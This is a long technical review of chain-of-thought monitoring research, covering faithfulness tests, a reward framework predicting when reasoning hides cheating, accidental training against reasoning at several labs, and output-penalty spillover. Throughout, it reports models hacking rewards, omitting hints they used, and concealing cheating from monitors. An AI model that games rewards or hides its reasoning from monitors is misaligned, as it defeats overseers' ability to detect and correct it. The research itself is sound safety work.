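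The number of written steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that chains of thought add little power if their number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, but add more on sequential problems if it is proportional to the length itself. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that with no limit on the steps, a Transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

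These theorems prove that a limit exists but not where it lies for a particular model. Combining moves in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, reduces 1,000 moves to one in ten rounds. A network with dozens of layers might therefore handle quite a long list in a single pass if training had taught it how.

Text can also be necessary for the computation without being readable. The model could write an arbitrary symbol for each order of the cups and do the computation just as well. Korbak and colleagues therefore combine the two arguments in what they call the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, the model must use its text as working memory, and by default people can understand that text. They warn that other relevant reasoning may still happen outside the text.

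### Computing an answer or rationalising it

A second 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, explains why earlier studies had found so much unfaithful reasoning. As Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, the models in those studies could have answered without writing anything, so the text could be a rationalisation of an answer they had already computed internally. If a model needs the text to find the answer, a monitor should be able to learn from it.

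Lanham and colleagues give an example of a model computing its answer from the numbers written in its reasoning. In an invented population, 30% own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

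In Anthropic's example of rationalisation, a model is asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer: red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity. It also gets a hint that the answer is fish. The model writes a long explanation of why fish increases the risk, never mentions the hint, and answers "fish". Deleting the explanation would probably not change the answer, because the hint had already supplied it.

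The balance between the two varies greatly between tasks, as Lanham and colleagues found with their early-answering test. These are four of their eight tasks, with the share of answers that changed when they cut the reasoning short:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Average share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
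| Civil-service logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The algebra and science results fit the necessity argument well, but the logic results don't. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the model's answer while hardly improving accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning text even when it would be about as accurate without it.

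Reasoning also changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks. On addition problems of controlled difficulty, models depended less on their reasoning when they were larger or when the sums were easier. Whether a model uses its reasoning to reach an answer or to justify one it would have given anyway therefore depends on both the model and the task.

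Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They altered one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, removed everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The model followed the false step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on these benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively.

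But following a false step is only limited evidence that a model needs its chain of thought. Among the MMLU subjects, the rate of following false steps was highest for "global facts", at 53.7%, though these questions mostly test recall, which doesn't require a long series of steps. A model that is uncertain of a fact may accept a false step even if it doesn't need the steps to answer. A reasoning model in the same study followed fewer false steps, but perhaps because training had led it to check its work rather than because it needed the text less.

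### What models leave out

The best-known evidence against taking reasoning at face value comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Turpin and colleagues put biasing features into prompts, such as placing the correct answer in the same position in every worked example. The models tended to pick that position for the new question and wrote reasoning that never mentioned the pattern. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out, the experiment rules out a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

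Those models did not have the long reasoning training that later became common. In April 2025, Anthropic published hint-test results for two models that did, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's did 39% of the time. For a more worrying group of hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

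Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This doesn't contradict the necessity argument, which applies to whatever a monitor is trying to detect, in this case the use of the hint. A hint such as "the answer is C" is as easy to use on a hard question as on an easy one, and it saves more work on the hard one.

Anthropic also tried to increase faithfulness by training Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, where it would have to rely on its reasoning. The share of cases in which Claude mentioned a hint it had used rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on one test and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. Learning to use written steps on hard problems carried over only slightly to admitting the use of easy hints.

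In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. Claude learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the test environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often it invented an argument for the wrong answer. No reward depended on the reasoning, so Claude left out the real cause of its answers without any training pressure to conceal it. Anthropic acknowledged that none of its tasks was hard enough to require written reasoning.

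*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found higher rates in some reasoning models. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with public weights, and the rate at which they mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The classifier could explain part of the difference from Anthropic's figures, since Young's own results varied considerably with the choice of classifier. Young found that model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. This fits the idea that faithfulness depends on training, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of training because the models also differed in architecture and data.

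### Unfaithful but informative?

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, replied to these findings in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It argued that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as a report. On this view, a chain of thought can omit or misdescribe some things and still be useful if it contains enough to detect behaviour that matters.

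METR first pointed out that a model can change its answer on a multiple-choice hint test without using the hint. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 science questions twice, without hints. Of the 52 that the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second attempt had included a hint to the right answer, the test could have counted those 16 as unfaithful use of the hint. Anthropic's later work corrected for guessing, but the correction assumed that a guessing model is equally likely to pick any option.

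To prevent lucky guesses, METR used mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the models had failed in all ten attempts. It then added a total of 131 clues about the answers and measured how often a model could solve each clue without writing anything. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002.

METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness. Reasoning counted as faithful if the model either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2. It then gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning passes because it shows the whole calculation, even though the dream is made up.

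Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B produced 21,272 runs with clues that they could use only by writing out their reasoning. The reasoning plausibly failed the relaxed test in only three of those runs. A separate model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, then judged whether the first model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases of clue use and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without a clue. Even when the clues needed no written reasoning, it caught about 99%.

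That last figure is the best support for METR's objection, because the reasoning often didn't acknowledge easy clues. But the experiment made detection easier. The runs with clues used problems the model couldn't solve, while the runs without clues used problems it sometimes could, so a detector could do well just by checking whether the reasoning solved the problem. METR also told the models to use the clues, and noted that this may have made them mention the clues more. False alarms would also far outnumber real cases if clue use were rare. If 100 out of 100,000 runs used clues, the detector would wrongly flag about 3,800 others.

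A nudge is much harder to detect when the reasoning looks complete without it. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland asked models to make everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added an irrelevant remark about one option. There are always ordinary reasons to prefer one flight to another, so a model can justify its choice without mentioning the remark. A monitor that knew which remark to look for detected its influence in only 12% of the cases where it had changed the choice.

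The researchers then changed the task so that models had to reason before they could make the remark. Instead of writing that an airline had withheld wages, they spread the information over a chain of facts: one company operates the airline, another handles its baggage, and the baggage company was fined for withholding overtime pay. They lengthened the chains until models could no longer connect the airline to the fine without writing out their reasoning. This raised the monitor's detection rate substantially, but only to 51%.

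Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe two cases in which a monitor's success did not match the evidence from inside the model. On one task, a monitor could detect when a hint had changed the answer, although seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism. On another, internal analysis found evidence of what influenced the model, but the monitor did no better than always giving the most common answer.

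### Necessary for the answer, silent about its causes

Bürger and colleagues tested the necessity argument more directly by giving Qwen3-8B records of thyroid patients and asking it to choose among ten diagnoses. They counted reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. For each fact in a record, they compared up to 2,000 runs that included the fact with an equal number that left it out.

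The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the "query on thyroxine" field influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never used either fact explicitly. Rationalisation can't explain these omissions, because the model couldn't have reached the diagnosis before it wrote the reasoning.

The researchers tested whether the model worked through the laboratory values in writing and used a fact such as the patient's sex only when it produced the answer. They took reasoning from runs without the fact, froze the model's internal state for that text, and added the fact just before the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so the facts must have had most of their influence while the model was writing its reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention them.

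The cause may be harmless, since normal laboratory values can differ between men and women and the model may have applied the appropriate range without saying so. The study also covered only models of up to 31 billion parameters. Even so, it shows a gap in the necessity argument, because a model may need to write out its reasoning to reach an answer without writing a separate step for every influence on that answer.

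Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become monitorable in a model's text when it requires enough consecutive steps that are mainly about it. METR's harder clues meet this condition, since a model has to work through the arithmetic before it can use the answer, but the patient's sex can influence a model without such steps.

### Where the default holds, and what would end it

By default, a chain of thought is most reliable when the behaviour of interest is itself a calculation or plan too long for the model to carry out without writing it down. It isn't enough for the overall task to be difficult. For example, a model might reason for pages about a program it can't write, then decide to fake success by hard-coding the expected test outputs. It needed the pages to understand the program, but it may decide to cheat in a single forward pass and leave no trace of that decision in the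 text. If it could cheat only by rebuilding part of the testing system, it would probably have to plan that in writing.

Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most serious risks, such as sabotage or a model copying itself to another computer, probably require such planning, but they treat this as an open question. As people trust models with more important work, a model may need little thought to take a harmful action.

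Chains of thought could stop being informative by default. If models became able to do more without one, the necessity argument would weaken, even if the text looked the same. New architectures could weaken it faster, such as the designs Korbak and colleagues point to, which reason by passing vectors back through the network and might not need to put any thoughts into words.

Other changes would make the reasoning harder to understand, even though the model would still need to write it out. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to good answers, whether or not people can read it, and earlier research found that language models trained on outcomes can drift away from readable English. Rewards based on the reasoning itself are a more direct threat. In 2025, OpenAI found that when it penalised a model for signs of cheating in its reasoning, the model learned to hide them.

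The faithfulness of a chain of thought therefore depends on both training and architecture. Its wording is readable because of pretraining, and later training can change that. The model needs to write out steps when a task exceeds what its fixed number of layers can do, although training affects which tasks those are.

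## Which rewards make a chain of thought less informative?

Developers reward or penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought for many reasons, for example to save money with shorter text, to keep the text in the user's language, or to remove plans to cheat. Some of these incentives do much more than others to make the chain of thought less informative.

In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model cheated somewhat less than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. A strong penalty on reasoning can therefore stop a model from mentioning its misbehaviour without stopping the misbehaviour itself. OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to the reasoning of their most advanced models. Developers who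 want to show users a presentable version can have a separate model summarise the reasoning.

In other experiments, reasoning stayed readable even though training seemed to reward concealment. In March 2026, Max Kaufmann and three colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict before training which rewards would make reasoning harder to monitor.

### Splitting the reward in two

A reasoning model reads a prompt, writes reasoning *z* and then produces an output *y*, such as an answer or a program. Kaufmann and colleagues split the total reward into two terms:

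$$R(z,y) = R_{\text{out}}(y) + R_{\text{CoT}}(z)$$

The output reward depends only on the output (for example, whether a program passes its tests), and the reasoning reward depends only on the text of the chain of thought (for example, whether a monitor finds talk of cheating in it).

These rewards affect the model differently. The reasoning reward favours certain words. The output reward favours whatever computation leads to a good output, and on a hard task the model does part of that computation by writing. Trouble arises when the words that score well can't describe the computation that scores well. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward pair:

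- **In conflict:** no text that gets a high reasoning reward can describe the computation needed for a high output reward.
- **Orthogonal:** some text gets a high reasoning reward and also accurately describes that computation.
- **Aligned:** writing text that gets a high reasoning reward makes the model do computations that improve its output.

They expect monitorability to fall when the rewards are in conflict, stay the same when they are orthogonal and rise when they are aligned. Some examples:

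| Reasoning reward | Output reward | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Write only in capital letters | Pass the tests | Orthogonal |
| Write sound mathematical steps | Give the right answer | Aligned |
| Don't mention cheating | Pass tests that the model can pass honestly | Orthogonal |
| Don't mention cheating | Pass tests that the model can pass only by cheating | In conflict |
| Write very little | Solve a problem that takes many written steps | In conflict |

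The rule about capital letters is harmless because a model can still say, in capitals, that it is about to cheat. The two rows about cheating have the same penalty and differ only in how hard the tests are. If the model can do the work honestly, it can describe that work honestly and get full reward on both terms. If it can't, only cheating earns the output reward, and the penalty means the model gets more reward for leaving the cheating out of its chain of thought than for mentioning it. A single training run may contain both kinds of task, which could explain why OpenAI's penalty led to more honest solutions as well as more hidden cheating.

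This makes the pair hard to classify in advance. A developer who believes the model can't cheat on the tests will call the penalty orthogonal, and will be wrong as soon as the model finds a flaw in them. To classify the pair correctly, the developer needs to know which outputs can earn reward, including unintended ones.

"Orthogonal" is also a weaker condition than zero covariance in the Price equation, because it requires only that transparent text can score well, even if other text scores better. For example, a tiny length penalty looks orthogonal because a full solution still scores well, but training favours shorter answers whenever they are also correct.

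### Coin flips and backdoors

Kaufmann and colleagues tested their predictions on two tasks. In one, the model had to track a coin through a sequence of flips and give its final state, while a monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. Without a length penalty, a model might write that the coin starts heads up and that the first flip turns it to tails. Under a length penalty that conflicted with the task, the model used abbreviations, and its text no longer clearly showed what it was reasoning about.

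The model can still use a string such as "H T T H" in place of the longer text, so the reasoning may stay faithful even though a monitor learns little from it. This failure differs from hidden cheating, where the text describes one activity while the model carries out another, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

The coin task may also require little or no writing. If each move either flips the coin or leaves it alone, the answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, and small Transformers can learn to compute that without written steps. A severe enough penalty could therefore lead some models to stop using the text. The abbreviations suggest that the models in the experiment still needed it.

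The other task concerned backdoors, hidden flaws in a program that someone can exploit later. The monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor, so a penalty for discussing backdoors conflicts with a reward for inserting one. On both tasks, the researchers compared several reasoning rewards, using ordinary reinforcement learning and an in-context version. In the in-context version, the model's parameters stay fixed, and the model adapts to the rewards for its earlier attempts, which are shown in its prompt.

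Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. This supports separating conflicting rewards from the other two kinds. It gives weaker support for separating aligned from orthogonal rewards, because under the framework aligned rewards should improve monitorability, and an improvement is hard to see when the reasoning is easy to monitor from the start. The researchers also designed the tasks so that they knew what each reward required. Developers of large models train on many tasks at once and may not know this for all of them.

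Models learned much more slowly from conflicting rewards than from the others. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to the models' strong initial tendency to write down what they are doing. Because the models rarely cheat without saying so at first, training has few examples of concealed cheating to reinforce. This could explain why some earlier experiments found no concealment even though their rewards favoured it. A short training run with no visible damage to the chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that two rewards are compatible.

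The framework assumes that reasoning starts out transparent and that the model does important computation in it. It therefore predicts little about easy hints, such as those Claude learned to follow, mostly without mentioning them, under a reward with no reasoning term.

### Rewards that do not fit the sum

Writing the total as a sum excludes any reward in which the value of a text depends on what the model does next. Consider a grader that reads the whole transcript and deducts 0.5 if the model plans to cheat and then does so, but deducts nothing if it considers cheating and decides against it:

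| | Model cheats | Model works honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning discusses cheating | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Reasoning doesn't discuss cheating | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Discussing cheating lowers the reward by 0.5 in the first column but doesn't change it in the second. If the reward were the sum of *R*<sub>out</sub> and *R*<sub>CoT</sub>, discussing cheating would change it by the same amount in both columns, so no choice of *R*<sub>out</sub> and *R*<sub>CoT</sub> can produce this table. Silent cheating still gets the highest reward, but the definitions don't directly apply, because a discussion of cheating has no fixed score.

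A different joint reward could favour transparency, at least as far as the grader could recognise it. If the grader deducted points only when the reasoning and the action disagreed, open cheating would score better than silent cheating. A length penalty that applies only to correct answers also can't be written as a sum of separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer, because it depends on both.

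A KL penalty, a common part of reinforcement learning, raises the same problem. It discourages the trained model from moving far from its starting point by penalizing increases in the probability of text that the original model would rarely have written. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about flaws in a programming environment and asked the models not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. The reasoning was unfaithful in a run with a KL penalty, meaning it didn't match what the model then did, but faithful in a run without one.

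The mathematics of the penalty suggests one explanation. If β is its strength, π<sub>0</sub> is the original model and the task reward depends only on the output, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

$$\pi^*(z,y) \propto \pi_0(z,y)\,\exp\left(\frac{R_{\text{out}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

An open cheat and a silent cheat that produce the same program have the same exponential factor, so training multiplies the probability of both by the same amount. If the original model cheated silently nine times for every open cheat, the ideal trained model would keep that ratio, however often it cheated. A model that someone has just asked not to cheat may rarely write that it is cheating, so silent cheats could be more common from the start. Without the penalty, training could change the ratio of silent to open cheats.

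Golechha and colleagues present their finding as preliminary, and it rests on a difference between two runs. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, runs with the same settings sometimes produced opposite habits, so chance could also explain the difference between Golechha and colleagues' two runs.

The framework gives no clear answer for KL penalties. A KL penalty on the reasoning discourages the model from announcing a cheat, which looks like a conflict. But a KL penalty on the output also discourages it from cheating after harmless-looking reasoning. Which effect is stronger depends on what the original model tended to do.

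### Google's accident

An accident at Google provides the clearest evidence from a developer's own training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small, but Google had a comparable one without this pressure.

In the run with the accidental penalty, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. But solution traits associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures stayed roughly flat in the comparable run.

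The rise in those traits matters most because it is evidence against the harmless explanation that the model hacked less. The comparable run makes it unlikely that ordinary training for better answers caused the change. One pair of small runs isn't enough to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere, and a trait that usually accompanies hacking may sometimes appear in an honest solution. Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

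The framework would have predicted the loss of monitorability, provided that hacks still earned reward. That condition might not have held, because the developers had meant to discourage shortcuts. If the penalty had caught every shortcut in the solutions themselves, the model would have gained nothing by taking one, even if it left the shortcut out of its reasoning. The increase in hacking traits suggests that many shortcuts went unpenalized.

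However, it would not have predicted that increase. A penalty on mentioning hacking gives a model a reason to stop mentioning it, but no obvious reason to hack more. One possible explanation is that the penalty also discouraged useful sentences. A model that writes "this would be a hack, so I should fix the bug instead" uses the same words as one that is planning a hack. If it stops writing such sentences, it may also decide against shortcuts less often.

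### Reasoning exposed to Anthropic's reward code

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes came from three areas: using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

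*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (2026) reports that an earlier error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 to grading in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of Claude Opus 4 had also been open to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

Showing the reasoning to a grader doesn't necessarily put training pressure on it. If a program checks only whether a spreadsheet has the right total, its score will be the same whatever the reasoning contains, so the reasoning reward is zero. One commenter on the post argued that this was probably the case in all three areas, because what matters in such tasks is whether the model completed them. A reply pointed out that a reward model may also apply general rules about good conduct, in which case it would probably penalize a stated intention to cheat.

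Anthropic reports that the reward code sometimes included preference models, the kind of reward model used in RLHF, and acknowledges that this would have put some supervision on the reasoning. Nobody outside the company can tell how often these models lowered a score because of something in the reasoning, or whether the model being trained could get more reward by misbehaving on those tasks. Without both facts, we can't use the framework to classify the rewards. We can only predict that monitorability should suffer on tasks where misbehaviour increased the reward and the grader gave lower scores to reasoning that mentioned it.

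To get the first fact, a developer can take finished transcripts, change only the reasoning and see whether the reward changes, as the post suggests. If it doesn't, the exposure was harmless on those transcripts. The post also estimates that reading the exact input to the reward function for 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the larger error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one affected episode is above 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only about 1%, so a developer would need an automatic test.

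Anthropic also disclosed a second way that judgments about reasoning entered the training. It had filtered some of the data for supervised fine-tuning, which came from transcripts of earlier models, with tools that could read the chain of thought. Like a reward, a filter can favour reasoning that leaves out misbehaviour. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour and 90 of those mention it in the chain of thought. A filter that removes those 90 leaves 910 transcripts, of which 10 contain misbehaviour. The new model is then trained on far fewer examples of misbehaviour, but none of them mention it in the chain of thought. Anthropic did not describe what its filters looked for, so they may not have had this effect.

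### Did the exposure do any harm?

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. In one reassuring test, the model did just as well on mathematics problems when a paraphrase replaced its own reasoning, so it was probably not relying on a hidden code in the wording. But the error mainly affected other kinds of task. A paraphrase test also can't detect when a model leaves something out of its reasoning, such as an intention to cheat, because the paraphrase will leave it out too.

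By August, Anthropic had found more cases. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its new estimates of the share of training episodes with exposed reasoning:

| Model | Estimated share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8%, perhaps because the new figures count only episodes that Anthropic trained on. But thezvi describes the figures as lower bounds, and Anthropic admitted that it had more than once believed it had removed almost all such leaks and then found others.

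According to thezvi, Anthropic now believed that the exposure had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor. It based this on the model's results on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic did not see signs that the reasoning had become less faithful in other respects.

This fits the framework's conditional prediction but is weaker evidence than Google's, because there was no comparable run without the exposure. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model might hide a side task better regardless of what its graders had read. The August figures don't resolve this, because the model with the most exposure was also a large step up in ability.

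*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* guesses that training pressure on reasoning probably changes what a model tends to write when it doesn't need to, more than it improves the model's ability to do hard reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's own argument for the safety of Mythos Preview relies on a similar distinction. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning gives a complete account, but it expects that if a topic is missing from the text, the model is not doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it. If both are right, this pressure threatens the statements a model could leave out without doing its work any worse, while a long plan would remain visible.

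The same post praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept its models' reasoning free of such pressure, but OpenAI then found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI has a policy against this, and it discovered the mistake with a new automatic detection system. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the graders were language models that read transcripts and produced scores for use in the reward. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

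That result is compatible with the framework, but several other results would have been too. The graders may not have penalised anything the models needed to write. The rewards may have been in conflict but too weak, or present in too few episodes, to overcome the models' tendency to write openly. Or the tests may have missed a change in some rare behaviour. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI would have to measure how much the scores depended on the reasoning, and on which tasks, before looking at how the models turned out.

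## Can a chain of thought degrade when no reward touches it?

A developer can avoid the kind of mistakes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported by never letting a grader read the chain of thought and basing every reward only on the final output. OpenAI proposed roughly this policy in 2025. Training under it can still optimize the chain of thought incidentally, and later experiments found several ways in which the reasoning can become less informative.

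### Penalties on the output can reach the reasoning

Developers often penalise outputs that look unsafe. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, Drori, Marks and colleagues showed that such a penalty can change the reasoning too, and called the effect feedback spillover. The standard update rule of reinforcement learning shows how this happens. Let *x* be the prompt, *z* the reasoning and *y* the output, with a task reward *T* and a penalty *P* that both depend only on the output. Training moves the model's parameters in the direction

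$$\mathbb{E}\big[(T(y) - P(y))\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)\big)\big]$$

The first gradient makes the reasoning more likely, and the second makes the output more likely given that reasoning. The same reward multiplies both, so the penalty affects the reasoning even though no grader has read it.

Suppose a model can do its task only by reading an answer key, and loses one point whenever its output mentions the key. The output mentions the key 60% of the time when the reasoning does, and 20% of the time when the reasoning doesn't. Reasoning that leaves out the key therefore scores 0.4 points more on average, so training makes such reasoning more common. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover, because it happens when later tokens depend on earlier ones.

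Parametric spillover happens because the same parameters produce both the chain of thought and the output. A model that learns not to mention the key in its outputs may also stop mentioning it in its chain of thought.

Drori and colleagues proposed a remedy for each. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the reasoning's share of the update:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[T(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + (T(y) - P(y))\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

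The other remedy, "mind and face", uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so that training the second can't change the parameters of the first. On its own, it doesn't remove conditional spillover, because the reasoning model still gets more reward when its text leads to harmless-looking outputs.

Spillover also exposes a gap in Kaufmann and colleagues' framework. When the reasoning text isn't rewarded, every text scores the same on the reasoning reward, so their definitions class that reward and the output reward as orthogonal and predict no loss of monitorability. But the output reward still favours reasoning that tends to be followed by high-scoring outputs.

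Drori and colleagues tested spillover in three settings and averaged ten training runs for each result.

In the first, Qwen3-8B had to submit the answer to a puzzle by running a Python script. The answers were random, so the only reliable way to find one was to read it in the script's code. Training penalised outputs that contained the word "verifier" or, in other runs, outputs that a language model judged to be discussing the script's code. Under both penalties, the model still submitted the right answer almost every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the code less often. Combining the two remedies removed the spillover and kept the reward high.

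In another setting, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were random but appeared in a hint. After training with a penalty for mentioning the hint in the output, the model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning. Applying the remedies together preserved mentions of the hint but reduced the training reward almost to zero, and each remedy alone also lowered the reward. According to the paper's abstract, the remedies improve monitorability with no loss of performance, but this is true in only two of the three settings.

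In the remaining setting, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalised for writing the expanded derivative in its output. The expanded derivative disappeared from its reasoning as well. This isn't concealment, because the penalised behaviour was writing that expression, and the model had stopped doing so in its reasoning too. Drori and colleagues accept this, and treat the result as evidence that an output penalty can change how a model reasons.

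These results are compatible with the argument that reasoning is hard to hide when the task requires it, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing out any reasoning.

### Transfer to tasks outside the training

A developer could test for spillover on the training tasks and still miss it on other tasks. Hadida and colleagues looked for this in January 2026, using four sets of multiple-choice tasks that rewarded bad answers. In one, the prompt leaked incorrect grading scores. In another, the model was rewarded for agreeing with a belief the user stated. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on three of the sets plus 800 ordinary questions, then tested them on the fourth set and on a new set of dangerous medical beliefs.

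Some runs penalised only the summary after the reasoning, and only if the summary revealed that the model had exploited the leaked information. The trained models also exploited such information on the unseen tasks, often without mentioning it in their reasoning. In one medical case, the model claimed in its reasoning to be unsure about basic first aid for burns, then chose essential oils, as the user had suggested.

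The size of this effect is uncertain because the published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs rather than the average. The transfer was also less consistent when the researchers penalised the reasoning directly and then removed the formatting that marked the leaked information during training. It occurred for two of the held-out sets but not a third. A model could exploit every task without written reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about plans that a model must write down.

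### Rewarding only the task

Spillover still needs a penalty that gives the model a reason to avoid certain words. Anwar and colleagues also trained models with no such penalty. On three tasks, they compared a faulty task reward, which a model could get without doing the task properly, with a correct one. The reward didn't depend on a monitor in either case. At the end of training, the results were:

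| Task | Hacking, faulty reward | Monitor accuracy, faulty reward | Hacking, correct reward | Monitor accuracy, correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics (BigMath) | 99.1% | 31.9% | 2.6% | 90.2% |
| Formalising statements (Lean4) | 85.1% | 16.0% | 7.2% | 78.7% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 95.7% | 92.5% | 7.0% | 92.1% |

Hacking here means getting the task reward with an output that the correct check would reject. In the Lean4 task, the faulty reward checks only that the formal statement compiles, so a model can pass by writing a trivially true statement.

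The drops in accuracy on BigMath and Lean4 could each come mostly from the rise in hacking rather than from a collapse in monitorability. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 97.4% on BigMath under the correct reward and 0.9% under the faulty one, whatever the reasoning contained. On Lean4, its score would fall from 92.8% to 14.9%.

The share of hacks the monitor caught is more informative, and accuracy and the hacking rate together put limits on it. Under the faulty reward, the monitor must have caught between 31% and 32% of hacks on BigMath, between 1% and 19% on Lean4, and at least 92% on MBPP. So on two of the three tasks, a monitor reading the reasoning would have missed most of the hacks, even though training never rewarded evading a monitor. Results were similar on Lean4 with another model, Gemma 4 12B, whose hacking rate rose from 5.6% to 83.2% while the monitor's accuracy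 fell from 73.5% to 17.1%.

The models hacked too rarely at the start of training for these figures to establish that the reasoning got worse. The sample outputs are more direct evidence. Anwar and colleagues found in these reasoning that read like a real attempt, with correct intermediate steps, followed by an output that exploited the fault. The estimated mutual information between reasoning and output was lower under the faulty reward on BigMath but the same under both rewards on Lean4.

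The exploits were simple, which probably explains much of the model's silence about them. On BigMath, the checker accepted any negative number, and the prompt told the model that negative answers earned more reward. The model needed written steps to solve the problems, but not to put a minus sign in front of a number. Trying to solve the problems honestly also earned little reward, since before training the model succeeded on only about 7% of attempts. On MBPP, the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples of code written to pass specific tests. That may have made hacking easier to recognise in its reasoning, but they did not test this.

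### Does the model still use its reasoning?

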